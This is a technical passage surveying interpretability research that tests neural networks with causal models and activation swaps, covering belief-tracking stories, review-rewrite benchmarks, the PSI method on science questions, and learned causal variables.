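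The stories follow four templates, filled in from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents. In three of the templates, extra sentences state whether each character can observe the other's actions. If Bob can't see what Carla is doing, the right answer to what he believes about her cup is "unknown".

In real life, Bob might guess or ask. The prompt rules this out by stating that characters form a belief only by performing or observing an action, and have no beliefs about a container they can't observe. The right answer therefore follows from these rules, so nobody has to judge what Bob would plausibly think.

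The causal model for stories without the extra sentences gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second of its kind. It then answers in two steps:

1. Find the drink whose character and container have the ordering IDs of those in the question, and retrieve that drink's own ordering ID.
2. Use this ID to retrieve the drink.

Suppose the base question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the source, Carla and her cup come first, the drinks are different, and the answer to the same question is "tea".

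| Variable swapped | Base → source | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | coffee |
| Ordering ID of the drink | second → first | beer |
| The drink itself | coffee → tea | tea |

"Beer" is not the answer to either prompt, and getting it as the output would suggest that the network uses order at this point. If the swapped vector held only Carla's name, the network would look up her drink in the base and still answer "coffee".

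Prakash and colleagues tested each step on 80 pairs of stories that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly. The table shows the layers where the swaps had the expected effect.

| Information moved | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of character and container | the character and the container | 20–34 |
| The same IDs, with the ID of the drink | the drink | 33–38 |
| Ordering ID of the drink | last token of the prompt | 34–52 |
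| The drink itself | last token of the prompt | after 56 |

In the last row, the swap produced the expected answer in all 80 cases. The first row includes a more demanding test. According to the causal model, the network copies the IDs of the character and container to both the drink and the question. Swapping the originals changes both copies, so they still match and the answer should stay the same. The answer should change only if the researchers also hold the vector at the drink fixed. The results matched both predictions.

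For stories with sentences about who can see whom, the researchers added a visibility variable. Swapping the vectors at those sentences worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping them at the question and answer worked after layer 31. In between, the researchers had to swap both. They conclude that the network retrieves something about the observed character in these layers, probably an ordering ID. With only two characters they could not establish what it is, so the causal model has a variable whose content is partly a guess, even for its own template.

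The same steps appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, although there the researchers swapped only full vectors.

### Stories that do not fit the template

CausalToM is simple partly because many models fail at anything harder. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 72% of the stories right without the visibility sentences and 31% with them. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, all three of their larger models could still handle the stories without visibility sentences, but none could reliably handle the stories with them. They therefore tested only the easier kind of three-character story, on Qwen, and found the same mechanism.

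The researchers also tried BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories. In one, opening a gate releases water and causes a flood. If someone changes the story so that the gate stays closed, the rest of the text still describes a flood and no longer makes sense. A causal model would need variables for the gate, the water and the flood, and rules for how each affects the others. CausalToM avoids this problem because a researcher can change any character, container or drink without affecting the rest of the story.

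The researchers could therefore repeat only some of their experiments on BigToM. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the ordering ID of the answer was at the last token in layers 33 to 51 and the answer was there after layer 59, much as before. But the subspaces holding this information were quite different from those in CausalToM. The general procedure seems to work on less uniform stories, but a feature learned on the restaurant stories probably would not.

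A few ordinary events can take a story outside the template, as in this invented example. Bob fills a bottle with beer and goes home. Carla pours the beer away, refills the bottle with coffee and messages Bob to tell him. A reader would say that Bob believes the bottle contains coffee. If an edit removed the message, the answer should become "beer". The causal model can't supply either answer, because it has no variable for messages and the bottle is both the first and the second container. A researcher could add messages and refills to the causal model, but another story might involve a lie or a misleading label, which would require further changes.

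### Three ways to look up what Ann loves

A causal model can also lack a variable that the network uses on texts that do fit the template. Ordering IDs work well as an explanation when there are two or three characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists, where the network has to remember who loves what. They designed pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Base | Source |
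|---|---|---|
| First | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| Second | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
| Third | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| Fourth | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The researchers swapped the vector at the last token, just before the layers where the network retrieves the answer. If this vector holds a position, the network should look up the second item in the base and answer "jam". If it holds the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it holds a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

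As in the lists of statements described earlier, position explained the answers well only near the ends. With 20 groups, it explained about 20% of Gemma-2-2B-it's answers in the middle, where the name and the pointer became more important. A researcher whose causal model contained only position would count "ale" as a failed swap, although the network had looked up Ann's entry correctly.

The third possibility needed a separate test, because a vector that already held the answer would also give "pie". The researchers changed the source so that Ann loved cod, which is not in the base. Swapping the vector at the layer they had been editing did not make the network answer "cod", but swapping it one layer later did. The earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base.

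They then combined all three variables in one causal model, which gives each item i in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the position, the name and the pointer pick out. The first term is a bell curve because the network often confuses neighbouring positions. The curve's width σ depends on the position, and the weights for the name and the pointer also vary along the list. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which the researchers compared with the network's own on a scale where 1 means identical. The combined model scored 0.95 on average. The position-only model scored 0.44, below the 0.50 obtained by giving every item the same probability.

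Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote the form of this causal model by hand, but fitted its weights to the results of about a million swaps in the same network. The fit also depends on the kind of text. When they put filler sentences between the groups, the pattern stayed stable as the text grew tenfold. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the name had less influence, and position was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Weights fitted to bare lists would therefore give poor predictions for a long text.

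### Paying people to rewrite reviews

Restaurant reviews have no template, and no rule converts their text into a star rating, so Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had crowdworkers rewrite them. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked the workers to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise). A worker had to make the aspect positive or negative, or remove any opinion about it, and leave everything else as it was. The collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then judged each aspect, and five rated each text from one to five stars.

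The researchers illustrate this with a made-up review:

| Change | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food not mentioned | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Ambiance not mentioned | Excellent lobster, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |

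The worker takes over the main job of the causal model, which is to decide what changes with the food and what stays the same. To find out how the change affects a network N that predicts stars, a researcher runs it on the original x and on the rewrite x̃. An explanation method E has to predict the effect from the original alone, given the new value c′ of the aspect. Its error is the average distance between its prediction and the real effect:

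$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\tilde{x})} \text{Dist}\big(N(\tilde{x}) - N(x),\; E(x, c')\big)$$

The target is thus the network's own response to the rewritten review, whether or not a human would give the same rating.

In 99% of the workers' rewrites, most judges agreed that the aspect had the intended value. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. For a version of BERT trained to predict the stars, the effects of food (1.90) and noise (0.75) were similar to those in the human ratings, but the effects of service (1.42) and ambiance (1.27) were larger.

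Explaining this network was harder than expected. As a baseline, Abraham and colleagues used the network's output on another real review with the same aspect values as the rewrite. The table shows the errors for BERT.

| Method | Direction of effect | Size of effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Another review with the same aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
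| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

S-Learner predicts the network's output from the aspect values with a simple linear model, without using the network's internal vector. INLP edits that vector by removing the directions a probe can use to predict the aspect. INLP predicted the direction of the effect well but predicted its size worse than guessing would. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to movement along a direction for the aspect, and it predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance.

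The project paid 254 workers 25 cents for each rewrite and 35 cents for every ten texts they checked or rated. The 12,790 rewrites cost about 3,200 dollars and the star ratings another 2,600, not counting the checks on individual aspects. That is affordable, but it covers only four aspects of one kind of short text. Adding a fifth aspect, such as price, would require new rewrites.

### From a rewritten review to a swap

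A rewrite shows how a network responds to a different text, not how it should respond to an edited activation. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, connected the two. They trained a second network P to give the same outputs as the original network N and reserved part of its hidden state for each aspect. To change the food in a review x, they run P on x and replace the part reserved for food with its value on some other review s in which the food is bad. They train P to match what N outputs for the human rewrite:

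$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(N(\tilde{x}),\; P_{\text{food} \leftarrow s}(x)\big)$$

where CE is a cross-entropy loss. This is an interchange intervention with x as the base and s as the source, and the rewrite provides the expected answer.

Suppose the base is the lobster review and the source complains about cold pasta but praises the staff. The rewrite still has a rude waiter, so a swap that also transferred the praise for the staff would usually produce too high a star rating. The training therefore discourages changes to other aspects, much as the Isolate questions do in MDAS.

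The proxies predicted effects on CEBaB better than earlier methods, even when Wu and colleagues replaced the human rewrites with much cheaper real reviews that differed from the base in only one aspect value. But training builds the food variable into P, so a good score shows that P has such a variable, while N may work quite differently.

### A causal model that writes the text

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that scoring against human rewrites favors methods that edit like a person. On CEBaB, having a language model edit the review had worked better than finding a similar existing review. On their own benchmark, the best method of finding similar texts had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for the language model's edits.

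Their benchmark again uses a hand-written causal model, but this one describes how the text is produced. For job applications, its variables include gender, education and work experience, each with a rule and some random noise that determine its value. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement of about 300 words from these values, an outline taken from a real statement, and a short description of an imaginary applicant. To change the applicant's gender, the researchers set that variable, recompute everything that depends on it, such as education, and have GPT-4o write the statement again, keeping the noise, outline and description the same.

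This settles the question about Paris and Japan, since related facts change whenever the causal model links them. The researchers chose those links, however, and do not claim that they match the real world. They argue that this doesn't matter for testing explanations, because the network's response to the two texts is real either way. But this causal model has no variables for what happens inside the network, so researchers can't use it to identify which activations to swap. The ranking may also have reversed partly because the similar texts came from the same generator as the correct answers.

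### When many continuations are right

A drink and a star rating are short answers, but when a network continues a text freely, hundreds of continuations may be right. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran into this problem early, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, with an experiment inspired by the 2020 swaps in BERT. They used the language models BART and T5, which they had trained further on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers.

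Two texts start with the same description of the beakers. Beaker 1 is then drained in the first text, and beaker 2 in the second. BART and T5 encode the whole text before they generate any output, so the vectors at the description of beaker 2 can already reflect that it ends up empty. Li and colleagues copied these vectors from the second text into the first. The network should then continue as if both beakers were empty, a situation that neither text describes.

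Several instructions could come next. Draining beaker 3 or pouring beaker 4 into it is fine, but draining beaker 1 or 2 is not. The researchers therefore let the network write instructions and counted how many were consistent with the new situation.

| Network and state | Consistent with beaker 1 empty | Consistent with beaker 2 empty | Consistent with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, first text | 96.2% | 21.6% | 20.4% |
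| BART, second text | 24.1% | 87.7% | 16.1% |
| BART, after the swap | 86.7% | 64.8% | 57.7% |
| T5, first text | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| T5, second text | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| T5, after the swap | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

The figures for beaker 2 correspond to a Cause score, and those for beaker 1 to an Isolate score. In T5, the swap more than doubled the share of instructions consistent with an empty beaker 2, almost to the level reached when the text actually described beaker 2 being drained. It also slightly damaged the network's representation of beaker 1.

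Consistency is an easier test than matching a single expected answer. Without any edit, 40.8% of T5's instructions were consistent with an empty beaker 2, no doubt mostly because they involved other beakers. A network that only mentioned beaker 5 could get a perfect score for both. The scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with those of the unedited network.

Li and colleagues could check consistency with a program because they used artificially generated instructions. In their other example, which is closer to a story, you pick up a key that was the only thing in a chest. You might then use the key or do something unrelated, but you can't take an apple out of the chest. Suppose an edit puts an apple in the chest, and the label for the next sentence is "You take the apple". If the network writes "You close the chest, leaving the apple inside", the sentence reflects the edit but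 fails because it doesn't match the label. Someone has to read the sentence to give it credit, as the RAVEL researchers did for verb definitions.

Reviews have the same problem in a milder form. In 176 cases, two workers rewrote the same CEBaB review with the same goal. In most of these pairs, the majority ratings differed by at most one star. But changing the service from bad to good also shifts the rating by one star on average, so for a single review, who rewrites it can matter as much as the edit. Averaging over many reviews reduces this noise.

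### Changes that no question reveals

One CEBaB review reads, "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." A worker asked to make the noise level negative changed this to "an extremely loud restaurant", and the rating fell from three stars to one. CEBaB treats the drop as the effect of noise. But the edit also removed the mention of the hotel, which nobody noticed because being in a hotel is not one of the four aspects.

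In another pair, one rewrite begins "We hated our afternoon" and the other "We loved our afternoon". The judges labeled the first as negative about the ambiance and the second as not mentioning it. According to these labels, removing a complaint about the ambiance raised the rating from one star to five, although the worker had changed the customer's whole opinion.

Edits to a network can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher edits the activations for the lobster review to remove the opinion about food. The expected rating is three stars, but it would also be three stars if the edit removed the opinion about decor by mistake, so the wrong edit would pass. Asking the network separately about food and decor would reveal the error, and CEBaB has the labels for such Isolate questions. But these questions would cover only the four aspects the researchers listed, so an edit that made the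 network lose information about the hotel would still pass.

The belief stories have even fewer questions. In a hypothetical longer version, Bob fills the bottle with beer and then asks a customer for proof of age. An edit changes the beer to milk, and the network correctly answers that Bob believes the bottle contains milk. Bob's request no longer makes sense. The network might have dropped the request, or might now represent the customer as a child, but the only question is about the bottle, so the answer wouldn't reveal either change.

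Free continuations can reveal side effects that nobody thought to ask about. If the swap in T5 had also emptied beaker 5, the network might have left out instructions to pour from it or added one to refill it. But the researchers would have found out only if beaker 5 came up in the continuation and they had looked for missing instructions as well as wrong ones.

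## Science questions: taking the expected answer from the model itself

School science questions are natural text too, and no short program can answer them, but each answer is one of four letters. A causal model would have to contain some biology to answer, for example, whether the gas plants take in to make sugar is oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen or helium. But IIA uses only the expected answer from a causal model, so Muratore and Mathis leave the algorithm out. In their method, PSI, the researcher writes down the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and the unedited network supplies the rest.

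### From a list of answers to a target

PSI has five steps:

1. The researcher lists the possible answers to each prompt, one for each value of the variable. If the variable is the position of the right option, the list is the prompt's own four letters in order.
2. The researcher writes a rule for how the source should affect the base. For position, the edited network should favour each of the base's options as strongly as the unedited network favours the source's option in the same place.
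3. The computer runs the unedited network on both prompts and records the probability of each listed answer.
4. It applies the rule to these probabilities to get a target for the swap.
5. It swaps a subspace, as in DAS, and adjusts the directions to bring the edited network's probabilities closer to the target.

In step 3, PSI rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If oᵢ(x) is the i-th listed answer for prompt x, its share is

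$$q_i(x) = \frac{p\left(o_i(x)\mid x\right)}{\sum_j p\left(o_j(x)\mid x\right)}$$

Suppose the base is the coconut question from the multiple-choice task, with options lettered X, C, P and A, and the source has options K, B, Q and D. In the source, the network gives D a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.85, gives shares of 0.82 for D and 0.06 for each of the others. After the swap, the network should give A, the base's fourth option, a share of 0.82. If the network had wrongly favoured Q in the source, P would have the largest target share instead. The targets don't depend on knowing the right answer to either question, so the computer can pair prompts at random.

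The training loss compares the target shares, τ, with the shares after the swap:

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)}\sum_i \tau_i \log q_i\left(b \leftarrow s\right)$$

If τ puts all its weight on one answer, this is nearly the DAS loss, except that DAS uses the answer's probability among all tokens, whereas these shares ignore tokens that are not on the list. An edit could therefore do well in training and still make the network output a token that is not on the list. This happened with the carry at one layer, where the edited network gave the expected sum a higher probability than the other listed sum in 71% of swaps but produced the expected sum in only 46%. For addition, Muratore and Mathis therefore used a loss that also rewards keeping probability on the list.

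### Isolate as a yes-or-no gate

RAVEL needs a second kind of target, because an edit to the continent should not affect a question about language. Muratore and Mathis add a gate, γ, to the rule:

$$\tau = \gamma(b)\,q(s) + \left(1-\gamma(b)\right)q(b)$$

The gate is 1 if the base prompt asks about the targeted attribute and 0 if it asks about another. Suppose the targeted attribute is the continent, the base city is Paris and the source city is Tokyo. For "Paris is in the continent of", the gate is 1 and the expected answer is the network's answer for Tokyo, presumably "Asia". For "People in Paris speak", the gate is 0 and the expected answer is the network's answer before the edit.

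An edit that leaves one of the network's mistakes unchanged fails RAVEL's Isolate test but meets this target. The gate fits the purpose of Isolate better, because an edit that leaves a wrong answer as it was has not damaged it.

If the source is an entity prompt, such as a sentence about a football club, the network's output on it gives no value for the continent. The researcher then has to write a separate query about the source city and run the network on it once.

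Researchers have to decide whether Paris should stay in Europe when its country becomes Japan, and set the gate to match. Muratore and Mathis follow RAVEL and set it to 0 for questions about the continent. A researcher who thinks the continent depends on the country could set it to 1 for those questions too, and take the target from the network's answer about Tokyo's continent. The network's unedited answers can supply either target, but they don't show which one is right.

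### Four training targets for the same questions

Muratore and Mathis tested PSI on natural text using Gemma 2 2B and the easier set of ARC science questions. They learned a 16-dimensional subspace at the last token in layer 17, using all 2,241 training questions. The network answered 79.7% of these correctly. They then made 589 pairs from new questions and checked whether the edited network gave the answer that the unedited network had given to the source question. That answer was wrong in 111 of the pairs.

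They compared four training targets:

- *Full distribution* is ordinary PSI, with the network's shares for all four options.
- *Top answer and confidence* keeps the network's preferred option and its share, and divides the rest equally among the other three.
- *Top answer only* puts all the weight on the network's preferred option.
- *Correct answer* puts all the weight on the option that is actually right.

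The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited network gave the source's answer. The distance column measures how far its shares were from the source's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if they are identical). The last column gives the accuracy on the MIB benchmark's own pairs, which include only questions the network answers correctly.

| Training target | All pairs | Source answered wrongly | Distance | Benchmark score |
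|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution (PSI) | 94.8 | 85.9 | 0.020 | 70.03 |
| Top answer and confidence | 95.2 | 84.7 | 0.028 | 69.95 |
| Top answer only | 92.9 | 79.3 | 0.117 | 68.27 |
| Correct answer | 92.4 | 72.1 | 0.090 | 71.45 |
| No edit | 25.6 | 30.6 | 1.548 | – |

The gap between PSI and training on correct answers comes entirely from the sources the network got wrong. On the other 478 pairs, the published figures imply that both features transferred the source's answer about 97% of the time.

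Suppose the source is the question about plants, and the network wrongly chooses oxygen, the first option. If the feature holds the network's choice, swapping it should make the edited network choose the base's first option. But a label based on the correct answer would be the base's second option, because carbon dioxide is second in the source. That label doesn't reflect what the network has stored, which is what the swap tests. About a fifth of the training sources had labels like this, so the edit was expected to transfer a choice the network had not made.

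This conflict can't arise on the benchmark's own pairs, because the network's answers are also the correct ones. Training on correct answers scored 1.4 points higher there, which is about as much as the scores varied between runs.

Most of PSI's advantage seems to come from preserving the network's level of confidence. Even on questions it got right, the network gave its preferred option an average share of only 0.78, so training with all the weight on one option made the edited network too confident. Rescaling the outputs to correct for this reduced the distance for the correct-answer feature from 0.090 to 0.058, which is still about three times PSI's distance.

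The 94.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the test resembles Cause without Isolate. ARC normally letters its options A to D. If the base and the source both used these letters, a feature that encoded the answer's letter would score as well as one that encoded its position, and a full-vector swap might also have scored highly. The researchers report no full-vector score for these pairs. On the benchmark's pairs, which distinguish position from letter, the same feature scored only 70%.

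### What curated pairs and the correctness filter are worth

DAS normally trains on pairs that someone has chosen, each with a correct answer. Muratore and Mathis used the simpler questions about colours to measure how much the choice of pairs and the correct answers each help. They trained features for position at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B and scored them on the benchmark's pairs.

| Source prompts | Training target | IIA |
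|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's pairs | correct answer | 91.4% |
| The benchmark's pairs | network's distribution | 89.9% |
| Same prompts, shuffled pairs | correct answer | 90.1% |
| Same prompts, shuffled pairs | network's distribution | 89.9% |
| Only the 108 base prompts, paired at random | network's distribution | 84.2% |
| All 383 suitable prompts, paired at random | network's distribution | 90.8% |

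Shuffling the pairs lowered the score by at most 1.3 points. Limiting the sources to the 108 base prompts lowered it by almost six points, because the sources were less varied. Random pairing can make up for this by using every available prompt.

With the same amount of training, DAS scored 91.7% and PSI between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on how the loss treated probability outside the list. They differed more on the most informative pairs, where both the letters and the position of the right option change. DAS was right on 85.6% of these and standard PSI on 79.3%, but there were only 37 such pairs, so the gap amounts to about two pairs. PSI did slightly better on pairs where only the letters change, but an edit that does nothing also passes those.

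The correctness filter mattered even less in training. Without it, PSI could also learn from the 57 of 440 training prompts that Gemma got wrong, and PSI's score fell from 90.2% to 89.3%. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the score fell from 99.6% to 97.8%, but the unfiltered runs varied by about three points.

A filter also limits what a test can cover. If a network answers 79.7% of questions correctly, as Gemma did on ARC, it gets both questions right in only about 64% of random pairs. The filter removes the rest, including the pairs on which the ARC features differed most.

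### Requesting an answer without a source

Because the list of answers is fixed, a researcher can also specify the target directly. Muratore and Mathis trained a small extra matrix that converts a requested set of shares into a change within the subspace. In the colour task, the edited network gave the requested option 94.8% of the time (coincidentally the same figure as in the ARC test). With such a matrix added, a DAS subspace reached 81.7% and a random subspace 34.2%.

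The request can be one that no source prompt would produce, such as an even split between two options. But control was much weaker for the carry. The network produced the requested sum 63.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a swap from the most suitable source and 50% by chance.

Finding a variable and controlling it are also slightly different goals. When the researchers trained the subspace for both, control improved by 7.9 points but IIA fell by 1.9.

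### When the list or the rule is hard to write

PSI depends on the network clearly preferring one of the listed answers. On RAVEL, the list contains every country, continent and language in the data, each cut to its first token. When the researchers used this list to read a city's continent from the network, the top entry was correct for only 43.8% of prompts. PSI scored lower than DAS for all three attributes on both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. For the continent on Llama, PSI averaged 64% over all layers, only two points above a random subspace.

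The method saves little work for the carry. The list for 47 + 28 is 75, the sum with the carry, and 65, the sum without it. To write this list, the researcher has to do the addition and know what a carry does.

Restaurant reviews have a short list of possible answers, one to five stars, but no suitable rule for finding the expected answer after a swap. If a swap should transfer only the opinion about food, the star ratings of the base and the source don't determine the new rating, because each also reflects the service and the decor. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that their programs were easy to write and that more abstract variables may not have a clean list of answers.

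### Learning the variables from the network

PSI still needs a person to name the variable. Other researchers try to learn the variables themselves. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, start from recordings of a network's neurons, including some made while they intervened on it. They assume that neurons influence each other only through a few hidden factors. Each factor summarises some neurons and helps determine others. In symbols, neuron i affects neuron j if some factor k connects them:

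$$A_{ij} = 1 \iff Q_{ik} = 1 \text{ and } R_{jk} = 1 \text{ for some } k$$

Q records which neurons feed into each factor, and R records which neurons each factor influences. The researchers prove that if the network has this structure, the factors form a causal model that agrees with the network under interventions on its neurons.

Many sets of factors could fit the same links, so the researchers add an anchor assumption: every factor must have at least one neuron that feeds into it alone and at least one that it alone influences. The links then determine the factors, but not their order, values or names. For example, a factor that is 1 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise works just as well with the values reversed, as long as the later rules change to match. Someone still has to work out that it represents a carry.

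In simulations where the true factors were known and at least some of the rules were linear, the correlation between learned and true factors averaged 0.83. This is less impressive than it seems, because random mixtures of the true factors still gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 in the settings where the researchers tested them.

They also trained five small networks to decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. The natural causal model checks divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately. The method learned three factors from 96 neurons. The factor that best matched divisibility by 2 had an average correlation of 0.80 with it, but the best match for divisibility by 3 had only 0.06. The best match for divisibility by 6 had 0.37, which is no evidence of a separate variable, because divisibility by 2 has a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6 in randomly chosen numbers, since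 every multiple of 6 is even.

A measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave 0.32 for divisibility by 3, well above the 0.14 for divisibility by 5, which is irrelevant to the task. Saulus and colleagues note that a poor match might not mean the method failed, because the network could be using a shortcut that works only up to a million. So the low score for divisibility by 3 is ambiguous in the same way as a low IIA for the carry.

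### Learning from differences in behaviour

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's behaviour to decide which variables matter. In its example, a language model reads a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its answer depends on gender. This gives four groups of biographies: people with high incomes, people with low incomes, men with medium incomes, and women with medium incomes.

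The method learns a few numbers, z, from the network's activations. It assumes that changing a single one can be enough to move an example from one group to another. For some example x in group k and some example x′ in group l,

$$z(x') = z(x) + (0, \dots, \delta_{kl}, \dots, 0)$$

The number that changes between the high and low groups should represent occupation, and the one that changes between male and female accountants should represent gender. The researchers prove that this assumption, together with a linear link between z and behaviour, identifies the variables up to their order and scale.

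The method requires a single variable to separate the yes group from the no group, an assumption that can easily fail. Suppose a model answers yes only for male lawyers. Changing the gender would change the answer for a female lawyer, and changing the occupation would change it for a male painter, so no single variable separates the two groups.

The main test used real biographies, but Goyal and colleagues generated the yes-or-no behaviour from gender and occupation themselves, so they knew what the method should find. The numbers learned from Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an average correlation of 0.81 with these two variables. The average correlation was 0.54 without the single-change assumption and 0.51 for sparse autoencoder features.

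They then studied a real behaviour, Llama's refusal of requests. They grouped prompts by the probability of refusal and learned two numbers. On a plot of these numbers, harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts formed separate clusters, and the researchers interpreted the two directions as harmfulness and topic. They had no known answer to compare this with, and they say the assumption is hard to verify in such cases.

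### A causal graph for film reviews

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, learn a causal model of how a language model classifies longer texts, such as film reviews and symptom descriptions. They replace the correct labels with the model's own predictions, for much the same reason as PSI. The language model then proposes concepts that distinguish the predicted classes, and labels each text with them.

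To get more varied examples, they ask the model to rewrite texts one concept at a time. If a patient complains of a headache that gets worse in the light, a rewrite might remove the sensitivity to light. They keep a rewrite only if the targeted concept changed as intended and at most one or two others changed. These conditions resemble Cause and Isolate, applied to the text instead of the activations. But the same language model produces the rewrites and checks whether they meet the conditions, so its mistakes can go unnoticed.

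A standard algorithm for inferring causes from data then connects the concepts and the prediction in a graph. There is no correct graph to compare it with, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test whether the concepts that point directly to the prediction predict it well. For Gemini 2 Flash, these concepts predicted the model's diagnosis with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for sets that left out at least one of them. For film reviews, the figures were 80% and 77%.

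These gaps are small, even though many of the other sets have only a few concepts and so are easy to beat. The accuracies also show that the concepts are far from replacing a hand-written causal model. The rules for addition always give the correct sum, while a simple classifier using these concepts mispredicts a third of the model's diagnoses even before any edits.

### A learned variable as a standard of correctness

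A learned causal model can include variables that nobody would have thought to propose. Researchers can look for one even in tasks where they don't know the procedure, such as protein folding, an example Saulus and colleagues give. A learned model may also fit the network better than a textbook algorithm does. If a network tests divisibility by 6 with a shortcut, a causal model that checks divisibility by 2 and by 3 would give the wrong expected answers for some swaps, while a learned model might get them right.

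An expected answer taken from the network itself is not independent of the network. The school method of addition gives 32 for the carry swap in 17 + 25 whatever the network does, which is why a network can fail the test. A model fitted to the network's behaviour tends to agree with it, so agreement is evidence only on prompts and interventions not used in the fitting. PSI has a milder version of this problem. Its targets come from the network before the edit, but a person writes the rule, so an edited network can still fail.

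None of the three learned models has yet supplied the expected answers for swaps in a language model. Saulus et al. and Goyal et al. leave steering a network with their variables to future work, and Nussbaum-Hoffer et al. do not edit activations. An Isolate test would also need a list of what should stay the same. The obvious choice is the other variables in the learned model, but then a swap could damage something that model leaves out and the score would not drop.
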